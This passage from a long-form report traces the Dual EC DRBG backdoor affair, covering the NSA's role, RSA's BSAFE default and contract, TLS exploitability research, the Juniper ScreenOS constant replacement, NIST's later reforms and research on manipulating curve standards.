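This explains the outsiders' silence better than it explains NIST's decision. By the end of 2005, NIST knew from Johnson's email and Ferguson's warning that a backdoor was possible, and that the NSA had made the constants and refused a method that would have ruled the backdoor out. NIST's staff later told the panel that they had asked the wrong question, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?", when they should have asked whether a standard ought to include an algorithm that could have one. The answer to the first question seemed reassuring because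 NIST trusted the NSA, but the answer to the second would not have depended on that trust.

### The leaked documents of September 2013

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on documents from Edward Snowden about an NSA programme called "SIGINT Enabling" (SIGINT is short for signals intelligence). The programme aimed, among other things, to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence "policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies". According to one passage, the changes would open systems to NSA collection, while to users and other adversaries the systems' security would remain intact.

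These passages describe a programme but don't name an algorithm. The *Times* linked them to a particular standard, writing that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness Microsoft's two cryptographers found in 2007. It added that the agency had written the standard and pushed it aggressively on "the international group", privately calling the effort "a challenge in finesse". The first article didn't name Dual EC, though its description fits no other standard, and the *Times* identified it several days later. The *Times* also wrongly said that ISO adopted the standard after NIST, when ISO had published first.

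The public record establishes that the NSA supplied Dual EC and its constants, blocked a safer way of making Q, asked NIST to keep the algorithm, and ran a programme to weaken commercial encryption. It strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the NSA designed Dual EC as part of that programme. This inference rests partly on the reporters' reading of the memos. Nobody has published the secret number or an NSA document that contains it.

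The experts who reviewed NIST's files in 2014 disagreed about how strongly the evidence pointed to a deliberate NSA trapdoor. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the agency had created one. In a report quoted in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, wrote that the evidence supported the hypothesis that the NSA had been caught with "its hands in the cookie jar". Lipner saw "no clear signs of a deliberate attempt" by either agency to undermine the algorithm in what NIST told the panel, and noted that as far as he knew nobody had confirmed the Snowden allegations. The experts had heard mainly NIST's side, because no one from the NSA came to their main meeting and the NSA was still reviewing its correspondence with NIST for release.

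George rejected the accusation. "The NSA has never attempted to put a backdoor in a NIST algorithm," he says in Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography back door, say scientists*. He maintains that the agency generated P and Q randomly and doesn't know the relationship between them. But his evidence is second-hand, since he "was told" that they came from the system that makes secret values for the US government. If so, that could explain why the NSA classified the process and kept Johnson from discussing it, but not why the agency rejected a Q that outsiders could check, when NIST could still have certified the NSA's existing devices with the old Q.

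## How did Dual EC become the default in RSA's BSAFE?

NIST's standard offered four generators and left the choice to whoever built the product. RSA made Dual EC the default in BSAFE, and Menn (2014), in *Insight into the NSA's Weakening of Crypto Standards*, calls RSA the only major adopter to do so. Microsoft's SChannel and OpenSSL included Dual EC only as an option, according to *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*. Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, later defended the agency by writing that Dual EC was "neither required nor the default", which was true of the standard but not of BSAFE. Matthew Green quotes his letter in Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of "Extended Random"*.

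### BSAFE and its users

BSAFE was a family of toolkits, mainly for C and Java programs, that programmers used to encrypt data, create digital signatures and set up secure web connections. RSA (2006) wrote that popular software and devices contained more than half a billion copies of BSAFE technology, in the security policy it published as part of FIPS validation for its Java toolkit, Crypto-J. By August 2007, RSA (2007) put the figure at more than a billion. These marketing figures cover the whole family and don't measure how many copies ever ran Dual EC.

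RSA also promised that programmers could use Crypto-J to write secure applications "without a background in cryptography, mathematics or number theory". That is a reasonable goal for a library, but a programmer without that background has no basis for choosing a random number generator.

According to RSA's undated security policy for Crypto-J 4.1, a developer could name a generator in a configuration setting. If the developer left the setting empty, the toolkit used Dual EC whenever the program needed random numbers, for example to make a key. Cryptography Engineering reports that some ordinary Canon printers contained BSAFE.

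### The contract and RSA's reply

In December 2013, Menn reported for Reuters that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that set Dual EC as the "preferred, or default" generator in BSAFE, citing two sources familiar with the contract. According to RSA's financial filings, that was more than a third of what the division responsible had earned in the previous year. The deal was small for RSA as a whole, because BSAFE and its other developer tools brought in only $27.5 million in 2005, less than 9% of the company's revenue.

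Most of the dozen current and former employees Menn interviewed thought RSA had made a mistake in accepting the contract, and many blamed its move away from pure cryptography. In the 1990s RSA had led the campaign against the Clipper chip, which would have let officials with a warrant get around the encryption in phones and computers. By the time of the deal, its research lab had moved from California to Massachusetts and many of its top engineers had left. Former employees said nobody raised an alarm because business leaders handled the contract with little involvement from technical staff. Several said government officials had misled RSA by presenting Dual EC as a secure advance.

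In *RSA Response to Media Claims Regarding NSA Relationship* (2013), published on 22 December, the company "categorically" denied entering into a secret contract to put a "known flawed random number generator" into BSAFE. It said it had chosen Dual EC as the default in 2004, during an industry-wide effort to develop stronger encryption in which the NSA had "a trusted role", and that customers had always been free to choose another generator. RSA said it had kept Dual EC as an option because NIST standardised it and because it was useful for FIPS compliance, and had relied on NIST to settle concerns that arose in 2007. When NIST advised against Dual EC in September 2013, RSA passed that advice on. The company added that it never reveals details of its dealings with customers and had never signed a contract intending to weaken its products.

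Almost all of this is compatible with Menn's report, which he stood by. He had not written that RSA knew the generator was flawed, and some of his sources thought the NSA had deceived the company. RSA did not deny that it had a contract with the NSA, that the agency paid it $10 million, or that the deal covered BSAFE's default generator.

Nobody has published the contract, so we don't know what else the money bought. *RSA Response to Media Claims Regarding NSA Relationship* (Mitchell, 2013) quotes a mailing-list message in which Phillip Hallam-Baker remembered the NSA paying RSA to add elliptic-curve cryptography to BSAFE, and said people in the industry knew about it. If this was the same payment, the default may have been one term of a broader deal. But this is one person's memory from years later, and he gave neither a sum nor a date.

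On the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Felten called RSA's statement a "quasi-denial". He thought RSA probably didn't know about the flaw when it signed, although it might have wondered why the NSA was so eager for it to adopt an algorithm that was not yet fully standardised. Schneier was harsher. He compared RSA's statement to AT&T's denial that it let government agencies connect "directly" to its network, and treated both as examples of companies using words "to lie while claiming they are not lying". Felten's reading fits the evidence better, because nobody has shown that RSA's statement contains a lie. But the statement was evasive, because it did not mention the payment, which was the main news in Menn's report.

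### 2004, 2006 or later?

RSA dates its decision to 2004. Menn gave no year for the contract, but $10 million is 36% of the division's 2005 revenue, which points to a deal in 2006. Dark Reading's *RSA chairman calls for global intelligence community reforms* (2014) also puts the payment in 2006. Both dates could be right if RSA decided in 2004 and signed the contract two years later. But then it isn't obvious why the NSA would have paid for something RSA had already decided to do, unless the agency wanted to make sure RSA went through with it.

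RSA's security policies for Crypto-J, its Java toolkit, complicate both accounts. The March 2006 policy lists the toolkit's algorithms, including those without FIPS approval, but not Dual EC. Dual EC is also missing from the policy RSA (2006) published that November and from the one dated 1 August 2007. In all three, the toolkit makes its keys with an older generator, FIPS 186-2. The policy for version 4.1 lists Dual EC as the default. RSA therefore seems to have changed the toolkit's default after 1 August 2007, and probably after Shumow and Ferguson's talk later that month.

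There is some evidence against this. In its September 2013 advisory, RSA said that all versions of its toolkits were affected, including Crypto-J (Zetter, 2013, *RSA Tells Its Developer Customers*). Perhaps RSA meant all the versions it still supported. The toolkits for C may have switched earlier, which would fit Menn's report that RSA adopted Dual EC before NIST approved it in June 2006. But Green's conclusion that Dual EC had been BSAFE's widely deployed default since 2004 doesn't seem to hold for the Java toolkit. If the policies are complete, RSA introduced the default in the Java toolkit after the public warning, which is worse than leaving an old default in place.

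### Why make it the default?

RSA's chief technology officer, Sam Curry, defended the choice in September 2013. He said that elliptic curves had been "in vogue" and that hash-based generators had been "under scrutiny". RSA had hoped that a generator based on number theory would avoid their weaknesses. He also cited features in the NIST standard, such as continuous testing of the output and mandatory reseeding.

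Green went through these reasons line by line in Cryptography Engineering's *RSA warns developers not to use RSA products* (2013). He wrote that only one obsolete hash-based generator had been under scrutiny, and that it already had a fix. The draft standard that contained Dual EC also offered three sound alternatives, two based on hash functions and one on the AES cipher, and BSAFE implemented some of them. Those generators also had the features Curry praised. Curry had compared Dual EC's slowness to that of password-hashing functions, which are deliberately slow to hinder attackers who try millions of passwords. Slowness has no such benefit in a random number generator.

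Dual EC was slow, which should have counted heavily against making it the default, because BSAFE's customers included makers of small embedded devices with little computing power.

One important customer might still have wanted Dual EC, but, as Green points out in Cryptography Engineering, RSA could have offered it as an option instead of making it the default. McAfee took roughly this approach in a firewall management product that used BSAFE. According to Goodin (2013), in *Stop using NSA-influenced code in our products, RSA tells customers*, McAfee said the product supported Dual EC only for the federal government and its contractors, and used a different generator everywhere else.

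RSA's executive chairman, Arthur Coviello, gave the best innocent explanation two months after Menn's report. Coviello (2014), in *RSA Conference Keynote Address*, said that RSA had lost control of the encryption market. Export controls had pushed foreign developers towards free toolkits, and American developers followed after RSA's US patents expired in 2000. RSA decided to support open standards from bodies such as X9 and NIST instead of setting the direction itself. By then, its remaining encryption customers were increasingly the federal government and companies that sold to it. Making Dual EC the default in many toolkits, he said, "allowed us to meet Government Certification requirements". Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA 2014* (2014) noted that he did not discuss the $10 million contract directly.

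The commercial part of this account is convincing and agrees with Menn's revenue figures. A shrinking business that sold mostly to the government would have wanted to please a government customer. The part about certification is much weaker. Certification might explain why RSA included Dual EC, but not why RSA preferred it to the other generators. Crypto-J had passed FIPS validation without Dual EC, and version 4.1 offered two other approved generators, either of which RSA could have made the default. NIST's approval also could not have been a reason in 2004, because Dual EC was still in draft.

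A payment from a large customer explains the default better than any of the technical reasons RSA gave. But the payment doesn't show that RSA knew about a backdoor. Coviello said that RSA, like most security companies, dealt mainly with the NSA's defensive arm. Green observes that an NSA request to use a strange, non-standard algorithm would have looked deeply suspicious, but a company can hardly refuse when its biggest client asks it to use a standard one.

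RSA adopted Dual EC before it was a NIST standard, and the early adoption may have helped it become one. An official familiar with the proceedings told Menn that the NSA won NIST's approval partly by citing Dual EC's early use inside the government. If some of that use came through BSAFE, RSA later relied on an approval that its own decision had helped bring about.

### What RSA could have known

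In 2004 RSA could have seen that Dual EC was slow, that its output had some bias, and that the draft standard didn't explain its constants. The backdoor was not yet public. RSA belonged to the X9 committee, but there is no public evidence that Brown and Vanstone told RSA's representatives what they had found. RSA's own cryptographers could have discovered the backdoor from the draft, but missing it is forgivable. Letting a customer influence the default without a proper technical review, as Menn's sources describe, is harder to excuse in a company that sold security expertise.

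By the end of 2007 RSA had no such excuse, because the backdoor was public knowledge. Schneier, in Wired, had also named two safer generators from the same standard and pointed out that switching generators was easy. Felten thinks RSA's inaction at this point is the real issue. He argues that NIST's decision to keep the algorithm could justify leaving it in BSAFE as an option, but not as the default, because NIST had never recommended a default generator. RSA could have changed the setting without contradicting NIST or removing Dual EC for customers who wanted it. Even if RSA thought a backdoor was unlikely, the change would have given its other customers a faster generator.

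The concerns raised in 2007 already had merit, because Shumow and Ferguson had tested the attack with their own constants. Coviello said the leaks of September 2013 made it possible that those concerns had merit, but the leaks instead added evidence about the NSA's intentions. RSA had lacked evidence that the NSA had planned to use such an attack, and it should not have waited for that before changing a default.

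### Six years after the warning

RSA disclosed the default in its public Crypto-J 4.1 policy, and outsiders might have forced a change if they had noticed it. But cryptographers had dismissed the algorithm, and Green says the choice was so bizarre that none of them knew about it.

BSAFE's closed source code made independent checks harder. Researchers who later studied the toolkits, including Bernstein and colleagues, had to reverse-engineer the compiled programs to work out what the code did, whereas they could read OpenSSL's source directly. But closed code can't be the whole explanation, because the default was in the documentation.

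Developers who did read the documentation would have found Dual EC among the FIPS-approved generators. Some customers seem to have mistaken approval for a recommendation. In its September 2013 statement, McAfee said that the FIPS certification had "recommended" Dual EC for government settings, although NIST had approved it alongside the alternatives without preferring it.

Dual EC also caused no visible errors, because a generator with a backdoor works normally for everyone who doesn't have the key. The only symptom was slowness, and a developer who noticed a slow program would still have had to trace the problem to the generator.

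A comparison with OpenSSL suggests how much the default mattered. BSAFE used Dual EC unless developers chose another generator, while OpenSSL used it only if they turned it on, and apparently almost none did. OpenSSL's FIPS-validated version had a bug that made the library fail its own self-test whenever someone turned Dual EC on. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that probably nobody ever used Dual EC with OpenSSL, although some users may have quietly fixed the bug themselves.

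On 19 September 2013, RSA wrote in an advisory to selected customers that it "strongly recommends that customers discontinue use of Dual EC DRBG" and pointed them to instructions for changing the setting. This was two weeks after the first newspaper reports and a day after the news site Ars Technica asked whether RSA planned to warn its customers. The warning also covered RSA's Data Protection Manager, a product for managing encryption keys. RSA changed the default in its own current versions as well.

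In *RSA Says Don't Use NIST Crypto Algorithm*, a spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that RSA was recommending "a configuration adjustment", not telling people to avoid its products. The change may well have been that simple for developers who had the source code of their own programs. But a device already in use would keep generating numbers with Dual EC until its manufacturer issued an update and its owner installed it. The magazine quotes Reuters as saying it was unclear how RSA could reach all the former customers of its toolkits, or how those customers could reach their own.

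## How exposed were the products that used it?

Nobody has a complete count of the products that ran Dual EC. In September 2013, 66 of the 403 entries on NIST's list of validated random number generators mentioned Dual EC, according to Thales' *Of Cryptography And Conspiracy Theories* (2013). Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) reported that about 70 government vendors were still using it that month, but a listing only meant that a product contained the algorithm. Project Bullrun's *Exploitability in TLS* gives a higher figure, "hundreds" of certified implementations, perhaps because one entry can cover versions for many platforms.

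CERT/CC asked vendors on NIST's list how they used the algorithm. Its summary, *Dual_EC_DRBG output using untrusted curve constants may be predictable* (2013), names only RSA as having Dual EC on by default. Nine other vendors, including Microsoft, BlackBerry and the network equipment maker Juniper, had it in their products but switched off. Cisco had licensed components that contained Dual EC but said none of its products used it.

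So the danger came mostly from BSAFE, and the survey was poorly suited to measuring it. CERT/CC contacted companies that had certified an implementation of Dual EC, which would miss many companies that had only built BSAFE into a product. McAfee replied that it had found two affected products besides the firewall manager that used Dual EC only for government customers. It did not say whether those two products had the same restriction.

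### What the backdoor key would have opened

An eavesdropper with the backdoor key still needed to see enough of the generator's output to exploit the backdoor. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, released in April 2014, Stephen Checkoway and nine colleagues, including Green, Lange and Bernstein, measured how much this mattered.

They studied TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts web connections. When a browser connects to a server, each side sends some random values unencrypted and then creates secret ones.

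The researchers did not have the key to the official constants, so they made a new Q whose key they knew and put it into four libraries: the C and Java versions of BSAFE, Microsoft's SChannel, and OpenSSL. They recorded connections made with the altered libraries and decrypted them. They stress that someone with the real key could decrypt connections made with the unaltered BSAFE and SChannel in the same way.

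These are the worst-case times on a cluster of 16 processors:

| Library | What the eavesdropper has | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE-C | One connection | 0.04 |
| BSAFE-Java | One connection | 64 |
| SChannel | A series of connections | 63 |
| SChannel | One connection | 183 |
| OpenSSL, repaired | Most of the additional input known | 0.02 |
| OpenSSL, repaired | Less of it known | 83 or more |

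BSAFE-Java took about 1,600 times as long to attack as BSAFE-C, although both came from RSA and used the same algorithm. Much of the difference arose because the attack on BSAFE-Java relied on the random value that a TLS server sends unencrypted. That value contains only 28 of the 30 bytes in a Dual EC block, which increases the search from about 32,000 candidates to about two billion.

BSAFE-C gave an eavesdropper one long unbroken stretch of output across two public values, because it saved leftover random bytes for the next request. BSAFE-Java exposed less because it filled one of those values with a copy of bytes it had already sent and a fixed label, but the label revealed to anyone watching that the server ran BSAFE. SChannel created its secret key before the most useful public value, so the eavesdropper needed either earlier traffic or a longer search.

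Of the four libraries, only OpenSSL supplied additional input, which it built from the clock, a counter and the number the operating system gives each running program. An eavesdropper who could guess most of this lost almost no time, but every unknown bit of the counter doubled the work. The update that NIST added to Dual EC in March 2007 was not decisive for any of these attacks, because three of the libraries used no additional input and OpenSSL requested 32 bytes where a request for 30 would have made the update matter.

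A programmer could have made any of these choices for ordinary reasons of speed or convenience. Together, they determined whether the backdoor was suited to mass surveillance or only to selected targets. The researchers estimated that the electricity for one attack would cost between $0.00001 and $1, excluding attacks on OpenSSL, so even the libraries that took longer to attack offered little protection to anyone an agency had singled out. Breaking a BSAFE-Java connection in about a second on average would take some 38,500 of their reference processors, compared with 16 for BSAFE-C.

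The eavesdropper could also store traffic and decrypt it years later. With some types of digital signature, breaking the encryption on a single connection also revealed the server's long-term signing key, even if the server had made that key with a different generator. Anyone with the key could then impersonate the server.

In a May 2014 talk quoted by Bernstein and colleagues, Richard George, the former NSA official who defended the agency's role, said he had challenged critics to generate their own constants and show a recovery "in real life". "No one has done it yet," he added. Checkoway's team had published such a demonstration the month before. George may not have seen it, but there had been earlier ones. Shumow and Ferguson recovered the generator's state with their own constants in 2007, and a programmer, Aris Adamantiadis, posted code that did so in December 2013. Nobody outside the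 agency could show a recovery with the official constants.

The team also scanned the internet to estimate how many web servers were at risk, and got usable replies from 21.8 million. Only 720 carried the BSAFE-Java label. About 2.7 million looked like SChannel, but Windows did not use Dual EC unless someone turned it on. The scan could not count BSAFE-C, the easiest to attack, because it left no recognisable mark in its default form. The scan also covered only the standard port for encrypted websites, while BSAFE went into many devices that never serve a public website. The results are good evidence that few public web servers ran BSAFE-Java in early 2014, but they are little help in judging how exposed other products and devices were.

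### The certified code that could not run

Checkoway and Green found the bug that stopped OpenSSL's certified module from running Dual EC. Steve Marquess, who managed the module's certification, announced the bug for OpenSSL in December 2013.

The faulty code had by then passed the official algorithm tests several hundred times, because many companies certified OpenSSL's module again under their own brands. In normal use, a generator must check that it never produces the same block twice in a row, and OpenSSL's code mishandled the first block. The official tests ran the module in a special test mode where this error did not occur. Marquess concluded that such testing "isn't very useful for catching 'real world' problems".

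OpenSSL could have fixed the bug by adding one line. But any change to a certified module, even to fix a severe vulnerability, meant new testing and expense, so OpenSSL removed Dual EC instead. The developers had known of its dubious reputation when they added it, but a sponsor wanted the whole NIST standard, and certification took so long that they included as much as they could each time.

Microsoft's certified code had an error too. It carried out the extra update from the 2007 standard but discarded the result, so in effect it ran the 2006 version. An unknown share of the certified copies could not run Dual EC at all, so certification overstated its use. Certification also did not reliably show that the working copies followed the standard.

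### Extended Random

The two missing bytes in TLS would have been a nuisance to anyone who wanted to use the backdoor on a large scale. In April 2008 Eric Rescorla, a consultant, and Margaret Salter of the NSA proposed Extended Random, an addition to TLS that would have removed the problem by letting the two sides exchange much longer random values unencrypted. The US Department of Defense requested and paid for the work.

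The department's stated reason was that each side's public random value should be at least twice as long as the security level, for "cryptographic parity". Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* disputes this, arguing that cryptographers don't commonly use the phrase, that the proposal doesn't define it, and that TLS's existing 28 bytes were already ample. A server that generated a billion billion such values would have less than one chance in 10³¹ of repeating any of them.

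Extended Random does no harm on its own, because public random values can be any length if the generator is sound. Combined with Dual EC, it cuts the eavesdropper's search by a factor of up to about 65,000. For the two larger curves in the standard, ordinary TLS reveals too little of each block for the attack to be feasible, but long enough public values make it practical.

*Is Extended Random A Malicious NSA Plot?* (2015) lists Extended Random among five similar proposals made between 2006 and 2012. The IETF, the internet's standards body, published one of them, a general framework, as an experiment, but never standardised Extended Random. Green writes in Cryptography Engineering that the four failed proposals came from NSA employees or contractors who worked closely with the agency. He also says the NSA hired Rescorla to write a proposal that wouldn't hurt TLS and did not tell him its motives.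 Green has co-authored work with Rescorla, so this is a friendly account, but nothing public contradicts it.

BSAFE is the only software Green knows of that implemented the Extended Random proposal. The free Java version that the researchers examined in 2014 contained the code with a switch fixed to "off", and the C version had been compiled without it. They had no evidence then that RSA had ever shipped a version with the feature on. They cited a 2012 survey of TLS traffic that found clients requesting Extended Random in about one of every 77,000 connections. If BSAFE was the only implementation, those requests probably came from it.

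The missing evidence turned up in December 2017, when David Benjamin, who was working on the new version of TLS, reported that some Canon printers' web pages failed when browsers tried to use the new version. The printers contained BSAFE with Extended Random active, and RSA had given the extension the identifying number 40, which the new TLS used for something else. Finding the extension in ordinary home printers weakened the most natural innocent explanation, that RSA had built it only for government customers.

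Project Bullrun suggests that the NSA wanted Extended Random either because it wrongly believed that longer values improved security or because it wanted to make Dual EC easier to exploit. The second theory fits better, because the one library known to support Extended Random also made Dual EC its default. But the evidence from the printers doesn't establish which theory is right. Green warns that with backdoors "you never really get absolute proof", and Benjamin's report covered the extension, not which generator the printers used.

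### Juniper replaces Q, and then someone else does

The clearest case of a Dual EC backdoor in a shipped product was in Juniper's NetScreen firewalls, and it did not involve the NSA's constants. Companies and government agencies used these firewalls to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links between offices or for remote workers. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz, Rescorla and colleagues, 2016) and *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018) reconstructed the history of the firewalls' operating system, ScreenOS, from dozens of old releases.

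Juniper added Dual EC in ScreenOS 6.2, released in October 2008, more than a year after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. It seemed to take two sensible precautions. It used its own Q instead of the NSA's, a substitution Kelsey had not known anyone to make. It also planned to pass Dual EC's output through an older generator, X9.31, so that no outsider would see the raw numbers. ScreenOS's certificate named X9.31 as its generator, which is how Juniper could keep its certification with a different Q.

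The second precaution never worked. Two parts of the program shared a counter, and by the time the code reached X9.31, the counter was already at the value that meant the job was finished, so the program skipped that step and sent out raw Dual EC output. The certification laboratory missed this. Several experienced researchers looking for a bug in that routine in 2015 also missed it, until Willem Pinckaers spotted it.

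The same release lengthened the public random values in Juniper's VPN connections from 20 bytes, which was too short for the attack, to 32, which was ideal. It also began generating these values in advance, usually before the secret keys, so an eavesdropper could often decrypt a connection using only its own traffic. Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper device, installed their own Q and decrypted connections this way in three VPN set-ups. Some other set-ups would have resisted the attack, such as those that used the older version of the VPN protocol and also relied on a strong shared password.

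As far as anyone knows, Juniper's own engineers made all of these changes. Juniper has never explained how it generated its Q, so nobody outside the company can tell whether someone held the matching key between 2008 and 2012.

By September 2012, an intruder had got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with another point. The edit changed one constant and the expected answer to a self-test. Juniper then shipped the intruder's constant in official releases for more than three years. A separate edit, in an April 2013 release, added a hidden password that gave full control of a device.

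In October 2013, after the Snowden reports, Juniper said that ScreenOS "should not be vulnerable" because it used "self-generated basis points" and X9.31, so CERT/CC listed Juniper as "Not Affected". Both reasons were wrong by then, because ScreenOS contained the intruder's point and X9.31 wasn't running. Juniper apparently did not know this. It announced the unauthorised code on 17 December 2015, saying an internal code review had found it.

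Outside researchers worked out what the edit did within days. *Juniper* (2015), a post on Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, records the early discussion, including the suggestion that, if the NSA was not the intruder, a US backdoor effort had laid the groundwork for someone else.

Later reporting supports that reading. In a September 2021 article reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list, Bloomberg attributed the 2012 change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. Former employees told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to using Dual EC, and that Juniper added it to satisfy a large customer despite some engineers' concerns. The Department of Defense would not discuss its relationship with Juniper, and the NSA declined to address the allegations about the algorithm,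 according to Slashdot's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts To Clear With New Details on Hackers*.

The attribution relies on unnamed sources and a document that Bloomberg has not published, though the document makes the attribution stronger than a rumour. The account of the contracts would explain why Juniper adopted such a slow generator, much as the NSA's payment helps explain RSA's default. It doesn't explain the faulty counter or the longer public values, which may have been mistakes or ordinary engineering choices.

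Intelligence agencies call a weakness that only they can use NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Dual EC seemed to meet that description, which is why Schneier and colleagues rated it highly for control. But the intruder at Juniper didn't need to find the old key. Green explained in a thread, reproduced in Muffett's *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming*, that someone could "rekey" the system by changing 32 bytes. That would have given the intruder access and locked out anyone who held the old key.

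The replacement was also very hard to notice, because ScreenOS's output looked just as random as before. Checkoway and colleagues point out that an intruder adding this kind of access to a program from scratch would usually have to make large changes, which are more likely to be discovered. In ScreenOS, most of those changes had already been made in 2008.

Juniper's first fix, in December 2015, restored its own unexplained Q. The company did not promise to remove Dual EC until after the press had covered the researchers' findings.

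## What has changed in standard-setting since 2013?

NIST took nearly two years to formally remove Dual EC from its standard. In September 2013, days after the first newspaper reports, it advised people to stop using the algorithm "pending the resolution of the security concerns" and reopened the whole standard for comment until 6 November. It took the algorithm out of a new draft in April 2014, held another round of comments that winter, and published the final version without it in 2015. During this period, NIST also had to explain how the algorithm had got into the standard.

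### The outside review

In 2014 NIST asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology to examine how it made cryptographic standards. The committee recruited seven outside experts, including Felten, Rivest and Lipner. They differed on whether the NSA had planted a backdoor, but all seven addressed NIST's dependence on the agency. Vint Cerf of Google, one of the internet's designers, wrote that NIST must not be subject to "any kind of coercion or veto" by the NSA. The committee told NIST to hire more cryptographers, to use open competitions where appropriate, and to make sure it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

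The NSA had an effective veto under a 1989 agreement with NIST. A joint working group reviewed NIST's security techniques before publication to make sure they were consistent with national security. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and NIST could not proceed until it was resolved. The agreement was still in force when NIST published Dual EC in 2006, but the NSA hardly needed a veto because NIST deferred to it anyway.

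A 2010 version of the agreement dropped the procedure for disputes but kept the advance review. Felten asked NIST to check that the agreement respected the agency's legal independence. When NIST circulated a revised draft of its rules in early 2015, it reported no changes to the agreement, according to *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department. Representative Alan Grayson proposed an amendment to remove NIST's legal duty to consult the NSA, but NIST's 2016 rules still describe the consultation as mandatory.

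### NIST's rules of 2016

NIST published those rules in March 2016 as NISTIR 7977. They require NIST to publicly acknowledge any contribution that significantly affects a standard. If another agency's employees designed an algorithm, NIST must name that agency as the designer, even when the law prevents it from naming the individuals. This is probably the most useful change, because seeing the NSA's name beside Dual EC's unexplained constants would have given cryptographers a good reason to examine them more closely.

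The specification of a new algorithm must also explain its design, including where any constants came from. This would have forced NIST to write something about the origin of Q. But explaining a constant's origin doesn't prove that nobody holds a key to it. NIST could arguably have met the requirement by repeating the NSA's own account that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way.

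Felten had recommended that NIST design standards to resist backdoors at the technical level or, where that was impossible, disclose the risk and tell users how to reduce it. For Dual EC, he suggested passing the output through a one-way function, so that someone who knew d could not recover a point on the curve from it. NISTIR 7977 contains no such requirement. NIST does promise that it "will not knowingly misrepresent or conceal security properties", but that promise would not have helped with Dual EC, since Felten found that NIST had believed in good faith that there was no backdoor.

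NIST must now post and answer every comment it receives on a draft, including any the NSA sends during the public comment period, and publicly justify every substantive change. This is a bigger change than the minimum comment periods, which are 90 days for a new Federal Information Processing Standard and 30 days for a special publication, the less formal category that includes SP 800-90. The original draft with Dual EC was open for six and a half weeks, so it would have met the 30-day minimum.

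However, much of the NSA's advice reaches NIST in other ways. Technical staff from NIST and the NSA meet every month, and NIST promises to consider and acknowledge what the NSA tells it there, but does not promise to publish it. If restricted information materially affects a standard, NIST will make "every effort" to provide a meaningful summary.

These rules would have made Dual EC much more conspicuous, but they would not necessarily have kept it out. NIST still makes the final decision, so the outcome depends on whether its staff can judge what other agencies give them. Felten understood that by 2014 NIST had an expert on elliptic curves, which it had lacked when it approved Dual EC.

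NIST also promised to review the rules every five years. In May 2026 NIST's document history still listed only the 2016 version, although a review could have ended without changes. The affair doesn't seem to have driven many users away from NIST's cryptographic standards. Kostyuk and Landau call the standards' continued use, despite the lack of trust, "an impressive success".

### A statement of regret

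The closest thing to an apology from the NSA's side came from Michael Wertheimer, its former director of research. In the February 2015 issue of the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, he called the agency's failure to drop its support for Dual EC after researchers had pointed out the possible backdoor "regrettable". He was not referring to the algorithm's original design or its choice of constants. An NSA spokesperson later said that Wertheimer had retired in autumn 2014 and submitted the article after leaving, so it was not an official statement of regret.

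*Le Monde* wrongly reported Wertheimer's article as an admission that the NSA had planted a backdoor. In a letter that Notices of the AMS (2015) printed that June, a group of critics wrote that Wertheimer "works hard to leave the impression" that there was no backdoor but never directly denies that there was one, and that he leaves out evidence such as the memo about "a challenge in finesse". The complaint about omissions is fair, but the missing denial is weaker evidence because Richard George, another former NSA official, has denied the accusation outright.

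### Verifiable constants and their limits

Felten also recommended that NIST replace the elliptic curves it had got from the NSA in the 1990s with new ones, generated in a public process that would convince outsiders. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) explain why this is harder than it sounds in *How to manipulate curve standards*, which is written as mock advice to a saboteur. They suppose that the saboteur secretly knows how to break a small fraction of the curves that pass every public test, and must find one of these weak curves and present it as the product of a trustworthy procedure.

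Standards often call a curve "verifiably random" if its main constant is the hash of a published seed. The same authors, who call themselves the BADA55 Research Team on their website, object to this phrase because outsiders can verify the hash but not that the seed was picked at random. If one curve in a million is secretly weak, a saboteur can try seeds until they have generated about a million acceptable curves, then publish the seed that produced a weak one.

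To demonstrate this, the team searched for curves whose constant begins with "BADA55EC" in hexadecimal, which uses the letters A to F as extra digits. This feature is harmless, but only about one constant in 4.3 billion has it. The team tried roughly 2⁵⁰ seeds in two days on 41 graphics cards, and found three such curves that also met all the standard security criteria.

One response is to replace the designer's chosen seed with a familiar number such as π, which cryptographers call a "nothing-up-my-sleeve" number. Bernstein and colleagues list many that the public has accepted without complaint, including sines, square roots, cube roots and the golden ratio. But the designer still chooses which number to use, how many digits to take, which hash function to apply, and what to do if the first result fails a security test. Each decision looks innocent, but the possibilities multiply. The researchers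 limited themselves to 17 familiar constants and their reciprocals, for a total of 34 starting points. Another 15 yes-or-no decisions would turn those into 34 × 2¹⁵, or about 1.1 million, procedures.

They tested this on real standards. Plausible variations on the procedure behind the Brainpool curves, published in 2005, produced millions of curves, enough to find one with a weakness that affects one curve in a million. Microsoft had proposed a more rigid method that picks the smallest suitable constant, but plausible variations on it still produced hundreds of thousands. The researchers don't allege that anyone manipulated either set of curves. The attack also requires a secret weakness that affects enough curves, and NIST told the 2014 panel that researchers knew of no sufficiently large class of weak curves.

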